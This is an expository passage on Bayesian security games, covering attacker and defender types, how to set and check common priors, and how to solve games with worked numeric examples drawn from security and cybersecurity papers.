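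On a computer network, the defender may not know whether she faces an attacker at all. In *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, Zhu (2025) says a type can describe intent, capability, risk tolerance and expertise, among other things, and notes that users may be benign, negligent or malicious. The merge test separates all three. A malicious user who learns of closer monitoring may change his methods, while a negligent one may not know that he is doing any harm. The benign user does no damage, but he belongs on the list because if the defender locks him out by mistake, she loses the work he would have done.

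### Hackers with ethics, skill and motivation

*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) uses types to study whether hiding how a system works makes it safer. Each player is a hacker who picks a system and searches it for flaws. Searching an open system, whose owner explains how it works and welcomes scrutiny, has no cost, while searching a closed one has a cost *k*. Among hackers who pick the same system, the more skilled are more likely to find a flaw first. A good hacker reports the flaw so that the owner can fix it, and a bad one exploits or sells it.

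The simplest version has two hackers and two systems, one open and one closed, and finding a flaw is worth more to a bad hacker than to a good one. Suppose the values are 10 and 4, and *k* = 2. A bad hacker will pay *k* to search the closed system if that raises his chance of winning by more than 0.2, but a good one needs an increase of more than 0.5. At skill levels where the increase is between 0.2 and 0.5, bad hackers choose the closed system and good hackers the open one. Someone who finds a flaw in the closed system is therefore more likely to be bad than someone who finds one in the open system. Park and Park prove this whenever the bad hacker's reward is at least twice *k*. If his reward is smaller, both hackers may ignore the closed system.

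Their larger model has many hackers and gives each a level of motivation, which multiplies the value of whatever he finds. Bad hackers tend to be more motivated. In every equilibrium with one open and one closed system, whoever finds a flaw in the closed system is again more likely to be bad. The owner also cares whether anyone finds a flaw at all. If there are few hackers, perhaps nobody will search the closed system, which is good for her.

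Park and Park show that a closed system is more likely overall to fall to a bad hacker if there are enough hackers and very high motivation is more common among the bad ones. Their deliberately cautious estimates of how many hackers are enough, assuming one in five is bad, range from 6 to 4,303. The highest estimates apply when good hackers are almost as motivated as bad ones.

In this larger model, a hacker's choice of system depends only on skill and motivation. Two hackers who differ only in ethics still count as different types, because one reports the flaw and the other exploits it. The result comes from the link between ethics and motivation. Skill has the same distribution among good and bad hackers, and if motivation did too, the share of bad hackers among the finders would be the same for both systems.

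The conclusion depends on the premise that exploiting flaws pays better than reporting them, which Park and Park base on earlier research into the motives of ethical hackers. They also show that ethics can be treated as part of a hacker's payoffs, in line with Harsanyi's reduction. Each hacker then reports or exploits a flaw depending on which is worth more to him, including the effect on his conscience. The result assumes that searching an open system costs nothing. If it costs even a little, the result may fail for very large numbers of hackers, though Park and Park expect it to hold for realistic ones.

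### When the defender has types

An attacker may be just as unsure about the defender. *Strategic Information Revelation and Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) studies a defender whose type is the number of guards she has. Her payoffs are the same for every type. She can hide some guards by putting them in plain clothes, but she cannot show more guards than she has.

In one example, a police station protects two districts, A and B, with one patrol unit on some days and two on others, each equally likely. The attacker gains 8 from a successful attack in A or 6 in B, and loses 4 from a failed attack in A or 2 in B. The station's payoffs are the negatives of the attacker's.

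If the station reveals its strength, a weak station, which has one unit, splits that unit's time equally between the districts and gets −2 on average. A strong station covers both districts, so the attacker chooses B, where he loses less if he fails, and the station gets 2.

If the strong station always disguises one unit, the attacker sees one unit every day and cannot tell which station he faces. In equilibrium he attacks A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. The weak station still gets −2, but the strong one gets 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.8, because the attacker now attacks A on some days when a unit is there.

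Disguise can also hurt the station. If the station loses only 4 from an attack on A, its interests and the attacker's are no longer exactly opposed. A weak station that announces an equal split leaves the attacker indifferent between the districts. On the usual assumption that he then picks the one the station prefers, he attacks A and the station gets 0, whereas with disguise it gets −1.

Guo and colleagues prove that disguise never leaves any type worse off than openness in a zero-sum game. They also ran simulations with 20 targets and one to eight guards, varying how closely the two sides' payoffs opposed each other. They measured this on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for zero-sum, and tried values from 0.8 to 1. On average, disguise beat openness only above a threshold between 0.9 and 0.95.

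### A few types or a continuous range

A type gives every payoff an exact value, but no expert can say exactly how an attacker weighs casualties against publicity. Kiekintveld and colleagues let the defender give a probability distribution for each payoff instead. They then estimate, for any defence, how likely each target is to be the attacker's best choice.

The two-target game shows why this matters. Suppose all attackers are like type 1, except that success at A is worth *g* to them, where *g* can be anything from 2 to 4 with equal probability. Such an attacker switches to B at *p* = (*g* + 1)/(*g* + 3), which is 0.6 for the least keen and 0.71 for the keenest. The defender would rather he came to A, where she usually is, so she wants to guard A as often as she can without driving him to B. The table shows her best plan under different assumptions about *g*, if attackers who are indifferent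 go to A:

| Values of *g* she plans for | Guards A with probability | Loss she expects | Loss she suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 0.667 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 2.5 and 3.5 | 0.636 | 1.09 | 1.30 |
| Everything from 2 to 4 | 0.600 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Planning for the average attacker does worst, because the best defence against him stops at the point where he would switch to B, and by then half of the real attackers have already switched.

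Kiekintveld and colleagues tested plans in random games with five targets and one guard. They ran 100 games at each level of uncertainty, drew the attackers' payoffs from uniform or bell-shaped distributions, and scored each plan against 100,000 simulated attackers. Planning for one average attacker did very badly, often worse than guarding every target equally. An exact method that planned for a small sample of attackers did somewhat better, but it slowed down so quickly as the sample grew that it could handle at most seven attackers.

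Four approximate methods did much better at every level of uncertainty. Two of them used samples of up to 1,000 and 10,000 attackers. In separate games with only a few known types, both came very close to the exact answer, which suggests that their advantage came from considering more attackers. Another method kept the single average attacker but assumed he might choose any target within a set margin of his best one. It scored nearly as well in the small games, but only after the researchers found the right margin by trial and error, and that margin changed with the amount of uncertainty.

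In larger games, with up to 100 targets and guards for a fifth of them, the approximate methods still clearly beat planning for the average attacker. In all these simulations, the defender knew the true distribution of payoffs, which a real defender would have to estimate.

Exact methods remained slow for some time. The patent application *Optimal Strategies in Security Games* puts their limit at about 50 types, even with only five actions per player.

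### Mistakes in drawing up the list

"Saboteur" and "extremist" are one type if they have the same payoffs and do the same damage. Listing both does not change the solution if the two entries split that type's probability, though it doubles the attacker's complete plans in the two-target game from four to eight. If the modeller instead gives every entry equal weight, the duplicated type becomes too likely. For example, listing type 1 under two names and type 2 under one raises the probability of type 1 from 1/2 to 2/3.

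Records of past attacks are a natural source of types, but they leave out anyone the old defence deterred. Suppose an attacker has type 1's gains, loses 5 if the guard catches him, and gets 0 if he stays at home. If she guards A half the time and B the other half, an attack is worth −1 to him at A and −2 at B, so he stays at home and never appears in her records. If she relies on those records and guards A only one night in four, an attack there becomes worth 1 to him, so he attacks.

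Modellers also leave out actions that seem unlikely, but an action may be unlikely only because of the present defence. A type 2 attacker always attacks B if the guard is at A half the time. If the defender deletes "attack A" from his options, her best plan in the model is to guard B every night. The real attacker then attacks A and succeeds every time.

The option of staying away is easily left out of a model of the attacker. Pita and colleagues include it, and in one of their tests with two types of attacker, one type chose it once the police had two checkpoints. In Guo and colleagues' police example, the attacker must attack even when he expects to lose 0.4 by doing so. If he could stay away, leaving both sides with 0, disguise would deter him altogether. The strong station would get 0 with or without the disguise, so only the weak station, which has no one to disguise, would benefit,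 getting 0 instead of −2.

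## Choosing Nature's probabilities and checking that they fit together

Once the defender has a list of types, she has to give each one a probability. In the two-target game she used 0.75 for type 1, who prefers target A, and 0.25 for type 2, who prefers B. How a real defender can use such probabilities depends on where she got them.

### Records, intelligence and judgement

Records of past incidents come closest to Harsanyi's objective probabilities, which are long-run frequencies. Suppose the defender has logged 40 intruders, 30 of type 1 and 10 of type 2. The estimated share of type 1 is 0.75, but with such a small sample the true share could easily lie between 0.6 and 0.85. With only eight intruders, six of type 1 and two of type 2, the estimate is the same, but the true share could be below one-half.

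The defender's estimate can also be wrong if she learns the types only from the intruders she catches. Suppose she guarded A on 60 per cent of nights and B on the rest, while type 1 intruders always went for A and type 2s for B. She then caught 60 per cent of the type 1s and 40 per cent of the type 2s. If she arrested 30 type 1s and 10 type 2s, they made about 50 and 25 attempts, so the share of type 1 is two-thirds rather than three-quarters. She can make this correction because she knows where she stood each night, but she cannot correct in the same way for people whom the old defence deterred from trying.

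Intelligence concerns particular people at a particular time, so it can justify departing from the long-run frequency. The informer in the earlier example sends a tip on 60 per cent of the nights when type 1 is coming and 20 per cent of the nights when type 2 is. A tip therefore triples the odds on type 1, from 3:1 to 9:1, which is a probability of 0.9. A tip from a second, equally reliable informer would raise the odds to 27:1, a probability of about 0.96, if he learned of the raid independently. If he is repeating what the first informer told him, the odds should stay at 9:1. Reports also tend to use words such as "likely" rather than numbers, and two analysts may interpret the same word as different probabilities.

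For a kind of attack that has never happened, the defender has to rely on judgement. Harsanyi defined a person's subjective probabilities by the choices that person makes, so an interviewer can measure them by offering choices. She lets an expert choose between winning a prize if the next intruder is type 1 and winning the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red, and she varies the number of red balls until he has no preference. If that happens at 90 red balls, his probability is 0.9. This probability reflects what he is willing to act on, and it may be wrong. If a second expert's probability is 0.6, the average is 0.75, the same as the log's figure. An attacker who can read the crime statistics could guess the log's figure but not the experts'.

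### One table for everybody's beliefs

When both sides have private information, one distribution has to account for the beliefs of both. Suppose only the defender knows whether the store at A is full on a given night, when she would lose 5 there (type 1), or nearly empty, when she would lose 1 (type 2). The players' beliefs are consistent if there is a single table of probabilities for the four pairs of types, which Maschler calls a joint probability matrix, from which each type's beliefs follow by conditioning on that type.

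Write r₁₂ for the probability that the defender is type 1 and the attacker type 2, and label the other three cells in the same way, with the defender's type first. Conditioning on a player's type fixes the ratios within a row or a column. The ratio r₁₁/r₁₂ must equal the odds that a type 1 defender gives on the attacker being type 1, meaning the probability that he is divided by the probability that he is not. Call these odds D₁, and call a type 2 defender's odds on the same thing D₂ = r₂₁/r₂₂. Going down the columns, A₁ = r₁₁/r₂₁ and A₂ = r₁₂/r₂₂ are the odds that the two attacker types give on the defender being type 1. The product r₁₁r₂₂ divided by r₁₂r₂₁ can then be worked out in two ways, and they must agree:

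D₁/D₂ = A₁/A₂

If no type assigns a probability of 0 or 1 to any opposing type, this condition is also sufficient. To find Nature's probabilities, we can put any positive number in one cell, fill in the others from the ratios, and divide each by the total. With more types on either side, the same test applies to every block of two rows and two columns.

The beliefs in the informer's table pass the check because the defender's and the attacker's odds ratios are both 6. A defender with a tip has odds of 0.9/0.1 = 9 that the attacker is type 1, and a defender without one has odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so the ratio is 9/1.5 = 6. Attacker types 1 and 2 assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 to her having a tip. The corresponding odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so their ratio is also 6.

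Now suppose that the defender thinks the two attacker types equally likely whether the store is full or not, and that both attacker types put 0.8 on its being full. Both ratios are 1, and this table fits:

| | Attacker type 1 | Attacker type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender type 1 (store full) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Defender type 2 (store nearly empty) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each row splits evenly, as the defender's beliefs require, and in each column 0.4 out of 0.5 is 0.8.

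If the type 2 attacker puts 0.2 on a full store instead, the attackers' odds are 4 and 0.25. Their ratio is 16 while the defender's is still 1, so no table fits. The defender's even beliefs make the two cells in each row equal, so the two columns are identical and both attacker types must have the same beliefs about the store. The attackers' beliefs imply that a full store and a liking for A tend to go together, but the defender's beliefs make them unrelated. If she put 0.8 on type 1 when the store is full and 0.2 when it is nearly empty, the beliefs would fit again, with 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 in the four cells.

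Harsanyi's *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* proves that a table that fits is "essentially" unique. When no cell is zero, the players' beliefs fix the ratios between all the cells, so only one table can fit. The word "essentially" allows for games that fall into separate parts. Suppose an informer always correctly tells the defender which type is coming, and the attacker knows this. The two off-diagonal cells are then zero, and the players' beliefs don't determine how often each of the remaining two pairs occurs. Any split between them fits, but the choice makes no difference because both players always know which part of the game they are in.

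### When only the attacker has types

In most of the security games described so far, the defender has one type, so consistency is automatic, as in the two-target game. The table has a single row, which she can fill with any positive numbers that add to 1, however many attacker types she lists.

This relies on the attacker knowing the defender's prior, because a player's beliefs are part of her type. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) reproduces an example by the economist Faruk Gul in which the attacker doesn't know it. Applied to the two-target game, the defender puts either 0.4 or 0.5 on type 1, and each attacker type thinks the two equally likely. Her odds are 2/3 and 1, so their ratio is 2/3. The attackers' ratio is 1, so no table fits both players' beliefs. Her payoffs are the same in both cases, and she counts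 as two types only because the attacker is unsure of her prior.

How much the attacker needs to know depends on the order of moves. If both sides choose at once, he has to predict where the defender will be from what he knows of her reasons, including her prior.

If the defender commits to a plan and the attacker observes it, he doesn't have to predict what her plan will be. A type 1 attacker goes to A if he sees that she is there less than two-thirds of the time, whatever her prior. She can base her prior on a secret report or a hunch, and he need not agree with it or know that it exists. Any error in the prior still hurts her, because she uses it to choose her plan.

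### When no table fits

In Part III, Harsanyi advised using a consistent model unless there are special reasons against it. One argument for this is that a model can appear inconsistent only because the modeller has left something out of the types. His remedy was to add the missing information to the attribute vector cᵢ, which can change what the other players should believe.

In Gul's example, suppose the modeller asks why the defender would sometimes put 0.5 on type 1 and sometimes 0.4, and finds that the higher figure reflects surveillance reports. Such reports are more likely to exist when the attacker really is type 1, so a type 1 attacker should not think the two figures equally likely. If a type 2 attacker puts 0.5 on her using 0.4, then a type 1 attacker should put 0.4 on it. His odds on her using 0.4 rather than 0.5 are then 2/3, the ratios match, and a table exists. If the difference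 comes only from her mood, which is unrelated to the attacker's type, then both types of attacker can reasonably think the two figures equally likely, and the beliefs really are inconsistent.

When the players' probabilities are truly inconsistent, Harsanyi used the Selten game, in which every type is a separate player. Suppose attacker types 1 and 2 assign probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to a full store, and the defender guards A when the store is full and B when it is nearly empty. The type 1 attacker expects 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = −0.2 at A and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 at B, so he goes to B. The type 2 attacker does the same calculation with 0.2 and 0.8 and goes to A. Each player uses his own probabilities, so the calculation doesn't need a common table. The game has four players with finitely many actions, so Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium.

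When no single lottery over types fits every player's beliefs, the analyst cannot average over the whole game without choosing someone's probabilities. This means the analyst cannot calculate how often each pair of types meets, or the defender's expected loss from a plan before she learns her own type, without making that choice.

### Should rational players share a prior?

Harsanyi had a more general reason for preferring consistent models. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to disagree*, credits him with arguing that differences in subjective probabilities should come only from differences in information, so people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Economists call this the Harsanyi doctrine, or the common prior assumption.

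Aumann proved in the same paper that two people with a common prior cannot assign different probabilities to the same event if those probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on. Suppose two guards share a prior, receive different reports, and then have common knowledge that one puts 0.9 on type 1 and the other 0.6. In every situation consistent with this common knowledge, the first guard's reports lead her to 0.9, so the probability of type 1 across all these situations, which is an average of 0.9s, is also 0.9. The same reasoning for the second guard gives 0.6, but one prior cannot give type 1 two different probabilities across the same situations.

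People seem to disagree openly all the time, and the economist Stephen Morris counts this against the common prior assumption. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), he also asks why economists accept personal utility functions but have been unwilling to accept personal probabilities, when standard expected utility theory derives both separately for each person. For example, people don't consider a thief irrational for valuing jewels more than the guard does.

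Supporters of the doctrine can answer that "information" should include a person's experience, upbringing and even genes. That makes the doctrine hard to refute, but the shared prior then belongs to an imaginary person with no upbringing or genes, so a defender cannot learn it by asking anyone. Hanson (2006) gives a better argument, based on where priors come from. A guard has trouble defending her prior if she knows it came from an inborn suspicion that has nothing to do with how many burglars there are. Hanson concludes that if Bayesians' accounts of how they came by their priors match closely enough, their priors cannot differ, but a guard and a thief may not agree on how they came by theirs.

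Another defence of the common prior is that it limits what a modeller can assume. Hellman reports the argument that a modeller who can give each player any prior can produce virtually any outcome. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* replies that models with different priors still have definite, non-trivial consequences. The worry remains a practical one for a security planner, who could justify almost any patrol by attributing suitably odd beliefs to the attacker. But this is a reason to want some restriction on beliefs, and it does not show that real attackers' beliefs fit a common prior.

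Hédoin (2016) bases the assumption on symmetric reasoning instead, which would suit two officers who trained together better than an officer and an arsonist.

The statistician Joseph Kadane and his colleague Patrick Larkey raised a different objection in *Management Science* in 1982. They held that a player who accepts subjective probability should form beliefs about what the opponent will do from whatever evidence there is, then choose the best reply. On this view, equilibrium has no special status. Harsanyi replied that a player who expects rational opponents is not free to believe anything about them. Nau (2011), in *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games*, describes the disagreement as one between a theory that allows any internally coherent beliefs and a theory that requires beliefs to follow from equilibrium. Adversarial risk analysis, a later method of planning against an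 attacker, takes the first approach.

Kadane and Larkey's position is most attractive when the attacker is an amateur whose habits the police know well, since those habits predict his behaviour better than an equilibrium would. It is weakest when the attacker studies the defence and changes his habits, and Harsanyi's reply is most convincing in that case.

### Types that hold every layer of belief

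Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that types can represent every player's endless sequence of beliefs about beliefs, as long as the layers of each sequence are coherent. For instance, the defender's second-layer beliefs also cover the attacker's type, and they must give type 1 the same probability as her first-layer beliefs do. Each type in the model has one probability distribution over the facts and the other players' types, and the entire sequence of beliefs follows from these distributions. The model may need infinitely many types.

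The theorem does not guarantee a common prior. The beliefs in Gul's example are coherent at every layer, so they have a place in the Mertens–Zamir construction, but no joint table fits them. Lipman (2003) explains in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* that the whole infinite sequences determine whether the players' beliefs could have come from a common prior. A finite number of layers reveals almost nothing about this.

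His example is an asset worth either 1 or 2. The owner assigns probability 2/3 to the low value and so expects the asset to be worth 4/3. A buyer assigns probability 1/3 to the low value and expects it to be worth 5/3. All this is common knowledge and both would gladly trade at 3/2, which could not happen if they had a common prior.

Lipman shows how to imitate this disagreement with a common prior. In the simplest version, four equally likely cards decide the value, two low (L1 and L2) and two high (H1 and H2). The owner learns only whether the card is H2, and the buyer learns only whether it is L2. If the card is L1, the owner knows only that it is L1, L2 or H1, and so puts probability 2/3 on a low value. The buyer knows only that it is L1, H1 or H2, and so puts probability 1/3 on a low value. Their first-order beliefs, meaning their beliefs about the value, match those in the original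 model, but here they differ because the players have different information about the same deck.

The second layer does not match. The owner thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the card is L2, in which case the buyer would be certain that the value is low. With eight cards, suitably sorted, the mismatch moves to the third layer, and each further doubling of the deck moves it one layer deeper.

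Lipman proves that the same can be done in any finite model, to any chosen depth, provided that the players' priors give positive probability to the same possibilities. Ten layers of a captured burglar's beliefs would therefore not be enough to show that he and the guard had different priors, unless one of them ruled out something the other thought possible. The test with odds can detect different priors only because it takes every type's beliefs as common knowledge, which fixes all the layers at once.

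A shared prior can also be false. For example, a guard and a burglar may agree that the lock at B cannot fail when in fact it does. Lipman treats it as a separate assumption that the prior gives the true state of affairs a positive probability.

### A prior that nobody ever held

If types only record sequences of beliefs, there was never a time when the players had yet to learn their types. The guard always knew what she herself believed. Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, concludes that on this reading the prior stage is "meaningless", and so is the assumption that the players agreed at that stage. He calls the alternative, treating the prior stage as real, distinctively non-Bayesian. Dekel and Gul (1997), in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, add that even if everyone knows the model, this does not justify assuming that the players have a prior over its states.

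Bonanno and Nehring answer that the assumption says something about the beliefs that players hold now. Gul's own example brings this out. Imagine a ticket that pays its holder these amounts, in pounds, once the types come to light:

| | Defender puts 0.4 on type 1 | Defender puts 0.5 on type 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker is type 1 | 0 | 22 |
| Attacker is type 2 | 20 | 2 |

Each attacker type thinks the two columns equally likely and expects the ticket to pay 11. A defender who uses 0.4 expects 0.6 × 20 = 12, and one who uses 0.5 expects (22 + 2)/2 = 12. So it is common knowledge that the attacker values the ticket at 11 and the defender values it at 12. They agree to disagree about an average payment, and Aumann's original theorem does not apply because it concerns the probability of a single event.

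For two players, Bonanno and Nehring prove that the players have no disagreement of this kind, about any aspect of their beliefs, exactly when those beliefs satisfy a weak form of Harsanyi's consistency. Many results in game theory need a stronger form, which also requires that nobody's beliefs are mistaken and that everyone believes this. Bonanno and Nehring extend the mathematics to three or more players but are unsure whether the condition they use there has a natural meaning.

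A third party can also profit from the ticket. A bookmaker can pay the attacker £11.25 to issue it and sell it to the defender for £11.75. Both think they have a bargain, and the bookmaker keeps 50p whatever the types turn out to be. The decision theorist Robert Nau based a defence of common priors on ruling out such profits. In *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* (1992), he supposes that players reveal their probabilities and payoffs by accepting gambles, and requires that no outsider can make a sure profit from the group as a whole. Bruno de Finetti had long before applied the same requirement to a single person's bets. Nau shows that this requirement reconciles the common prior and Bayesian equilibrium with a subjective view of probability, without appealing to a time before the players had types. Nau and McCardle (1990) had already used this kind of coherence to answer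 some of Kadane and Larkey's criticisms.

The argument is strongest where people actually trade, because bookmakers can then profit from inconsistent beliefs. A burglar does not sell bets on his own type, so he faces no such pressure to bring his beliefs into line with the guard's. Another drawback is that Nau's solution weakens the independence between players that Nash equilibrium requires, so the attacker's choice of target and the defender's choice of post may be correlated, as if both were responding to related signals.

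## Solving the game when both sides choose at once

Once the defender has a list of attacker types and a probability for each, she can work out how often to guard each target. The calculation depends on what the attacker sees before he acts. If he watches long enough to learn how often she guards each target, she is in effect moving first, and a different method applies. If he can't watch, game theorists treat the two choices as simultaneous, even if he chooses hours after she does, because neither can react to the other.

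In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) consider the simultaneous-move model better when surveillance is costly, when the attacker has no insider, or when the defences are hard to see, as with undercover officers. But the model also requires the attacker to know the defender's payoffs, which they suggest is much harder to justify in practice than assuming that he has watched her.

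### The two-target game

The first step is to find what each type expects to gain from each action. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, give the general formula, which in the notation of the earlier sections is

U(a | t) = the sum, over all opposing types s, of R*(s | t) × (the average of u(a, b; t, s) over the actions b that type s might take).

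Here u(a, b; t, s) is the payoff to type t from action a when an opponent of type s takes action b. The formula averages over the opponent's possible types and the actions each type might take. In equilibrium, each type uses only actions that give it the highest U.

In the two-target game, let *x* be the probability that the defender guards A, which the discussion of types called *p*. Here *p* is the prior probability of type 1, which is 0.75. The defender has only one type, so an attacker averages only over the defender's two posts. As before, type 1 prefers A when *x* is below 2/3, and type 2 prefers it when *x* is below 1/3.

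The defender has to average over both types. If a share *y* of all attacks goes to A, her average loss is 3(1 − *y*) when she guards A and 3*y* when she guards B. She will randomise only if these losses are equal, so half of all attacks must go to A.

Three attackers in four are type 1. If they all attacked A, the probability of an attack there would exceed the required 0.5, so some must attack B. A type 1 attacker will split his choices only if both targets are worth the same to him, which means *x* = 2/3. At that value type 2 prefers B, so all the attacks on A must come from type 1. If *y*₁ is the probability that a type 1 attacker chooses A, then 0.75*y*₁ = 0.5, which gives *y*₁ = 2/3.

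The last step is to check that no player can do better by switching. Type 1 expects 3 × 1/3 − 2/3 = 1/3 at A and the same at B. Type 2 expects 3 × 2/3 − 1/3 = 5/3 at B and −1/3 at A, so he chooses B. The defender loses 1.5 on average at either post. Her loss averages 4/3 against type 1 and 2 against type 2. Type 2 benefits from being rare, because he would expect only 1/3 against a defender who knew his type.

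No other equilibrium exists. If *x* were below 2/3, every type 1 attacker would go to A. At least three-quarters of attacks would then fall there, and she would do better to guard A every night. If *x* were above 2/3, every attacker would go to B, and she would do better to guard B every night. So *x* must be 2/3, and she is willing to randomise only if *y*₁ = 2/3.

### Why the attacker needs the prior

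For any prior above one-half, the same steps give *y*₁ = 1/(2*p*). The defender's own plan hardly depends on *p*:

| Prior probability of type 1 | Defender guards A with probability | Type 1 attacks A with probability | Type 2 attacks A with probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | anything from 1/3 to 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | (never comes) |

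The defender needs to know only which type is more common, but a type 1 attacker needs to know the exact prior. Suppose he thinks the prior is 0.6 when it is 0.75. He attacks A with probability 5/6, so 62.5 per cent of all attacks are on A. A defender who keeps to her equilibrium strategy loses 1.375, but one who knows of his mistake can guard A every night and lose only 1.125.

Her average loss is 1.5 in every row of the table, including the last, where she is certain of his type. Openly learning the attacker's type does not lower her average loss in this game, because her losses are the same at both targets and he adjusts to what she knows.

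### More types and more targets

With two targets, a longer list of types adds little work. The defender needs half of all attacks to go to A, so she sets *x* at the median of the values at which the types switch to B, weighted by the prior. Suppose the prior is 0.5 for type 1, 0.3 for type 2 and 0.2 for the fearless attacker, who switches at 3/4. The median is then type 1's switching value, so she guards A with probability 2/3. The fearless attacker's attacks on A make up 0.2 of all attacks, and type 1 must add the other 0.3 by attacking A with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

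If her losses at the two targets differ, the required share is no longer 1/2. At the airport, she loses 4 at the terminal and 1 at the depot, so the required share of attacks on the terminal is 1/5. If saboteurs and thieves are equally likely, she guards the terminal with probability 3/5, the thief always attacks the depot, and the saboteur attacks the terminal with probability 2/5.

With more targets, there is no such shortcut. One method is to guess which targets each type attacks with positive probability, solve the equations that make those targets equally good for that type, and check that no type would gain by switching targets. With five types and ten targets, there are about 10¹⁵ possible guesses for the attackers alone. An equilibrium without randomising would be easier to describe, but *Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* proves that deciding whether a Bayesian game has one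 is NP-hard, even with two players. No known method solves NP-hard problems quickly in every case.

*Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium (2014)* shows that, for some fixed margin of error, finding even an approximate Bayesian Nash equilibrium is as hard as finding an exact Nash equilibrium in general, even with only 14 actions per player. When each type has two actions, a rougher approximation can be found quickly. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos turn every type into a separate player, as Selten did, and connect only types of opposing players. Their algorithm finds strategies from which no type can gain more than 0.191 by switching, on a scale where each type's payoffs run from 0 to 1. Type 1's payoffs span 4 points, so he could be giving up 0.76, more than twice what he expects in equilibrium. An approximation that loose is of little use in a game small enough to solve exactly.

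These results concern the worst cases. Researchers who model networks usually choose payoffs that they can solve with a formula.

### A company with hidden costs

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Network Attack and Defense Game Theory Based on Bayes-Nash Equilibrium*, introduce Nature as a "virtual player" numbered 0. In their opening example, Nature draws the defender's type. A company finds defence either expensive or cheap, and the attacker does not know which. Each cell gives the company's payoff and then the attacker's:

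| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| High-cost company defends | 0, −1 | 2, 0 |
| High-cost company does not | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Low-cost company defends | 1.5, −1 | 3.5, 0 |
| Low-cost company does not | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |

(Liu and colleagues print −2 for an attack on a defended low-cost company, but their solution fits −1.)

The high-cost company never defends, because defending leaves it worse off no matter what the attacker does. The low-cost company defends if the probability of an attack is below one-half. Let *h* be the prior probability of high costs and *z* the probability that a low-cost company defends. The attacker expects a payoff of 1 − 2(1 − *h*)*z* from attacking, so he attacks if *z* is below 1/(2(1 − *h*)).

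For any *h*, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker attacks and nobody defends. If *h* is at most one-half, there is another in which the low-cost company defends and the attacker stays away. If *h* is below one-half, there is also a third, in which the attacker and the low-cost company both randomise.

Liu and colleagues then apply the method to a penetration test, an attempt to break into a company's web service. The tester could guess an administrator's password, upload a malicious file, or use SQL injection, which smuggles database commands into a web form. The company again has high or low defence costs, with a prior of 0.3 and 0.7. Here, each side chooses a level of effort instead of one of two actions. To find a best response, Liu and colleagues differentiate a player's payoff with respect to that player's own effort and set the result to zero. Solving these equations together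 gives the equilibrium payoffs:

| Point of attack | Chance that an attack succeeds | High-cost company | Low-cost company | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | 0.2 | 2.47 | 2.14 | 5.66 |
| SQL injection | 0.6 | 3.21 | 2.98 | 7.20 |
| File upload | 0.5 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 6.72 |

The published table lists the attacker's payoff for the file upload as 2.72, but the formula used for the other entries gives 6.72. SQL injection is his best choice with either value. The tester started with SQL injection and obtained data from the company's database.

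Liu and colleagues measured only one of the inputs. They compared passwords leaked from the company with a standard guessing dictionary and found that the dictionary covered 20 per cent of them. They judged the other two chances of success from the kind of software the company ran, and the prior from its attitude to security. They also set a "risk premium", a term in the attacker's payoff, at 10 without deriving it.

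The successful break-in is weak evidence for the model, because the model's ranking of the three points follows their assumed chances of success. A tester who tried the point most likely to succeed, without any game theory, would also have started with SQL injection. The payoffs are odd too, because the company's payoff rises with the attacker's effort and is highest at the point where the company is most vulnerable. At the password point, the high-cost company puts in more than twice as much effort as the low-cost one (3.51 against 1.64, in no stated unit).

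Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian games for optimal cybersecurity investment with incomplete information on the attacker*, use the same method with payoffs in dollars. A successful attack on a piece of equipment costs the defender $1,000, and the attacker gains the same amount. The attacker has high capability with probability 0.6 and low capability otherwise. If the defender spends *d* and the attacker spends *e*, the attack succeeds with probability *e*/(α(*d* + *e* + 5)), where α is 5 for high capability and 10 for low. In equilibrium, the defender spends $33.97, the high-capability attacker $49.31 and the low-capability attacker $23.46. Each player spends until another dollar would return only a dollar. The defender's total cost, including expected damage, is $116.03. The payoffs are sensible in that more attack effort always hurts the defender, but every input is a nominal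 value, and Zhao and colleagues leave determining realistic ones to future work.

### Damage-seekers and infiltrators

The attackers in the two-target game differ in what they want from each target. Xu and Baykal-Gürsoy's *Cost-Efficient Network Protection Games Against Uncertain Types of Cyber-Attackers* includes a damage-seeker, who wants to destroy as much value as possible, and an infiltrator, who wants only to get into the network and doesn't care which node he attacks. Garnaev, Baykal-Gürsoy and Poor had already studied these two types in *Incorporating attack-type uncertainty into network protection* (2014), but without the cost of defence.

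Each node *i* has a value Cᵢ. The defender divides up to one unit of effort among the nodes, the attacker divides exactly one, and they choose at the same time. If they put xᵢ and yᵢ on node *i*, the attack succeeds there with probability (1 − dᵢxᵢ)yᵢ, where dᵢ measures how well defence works at that node. The defender wants to minimise the expected damage plus gᵢ for each unit of effort at node *i*. The prior probability α of a damage-seeker serves as the chance move, though Xu and Baykal-Gürsoy do not name Nature as a player.

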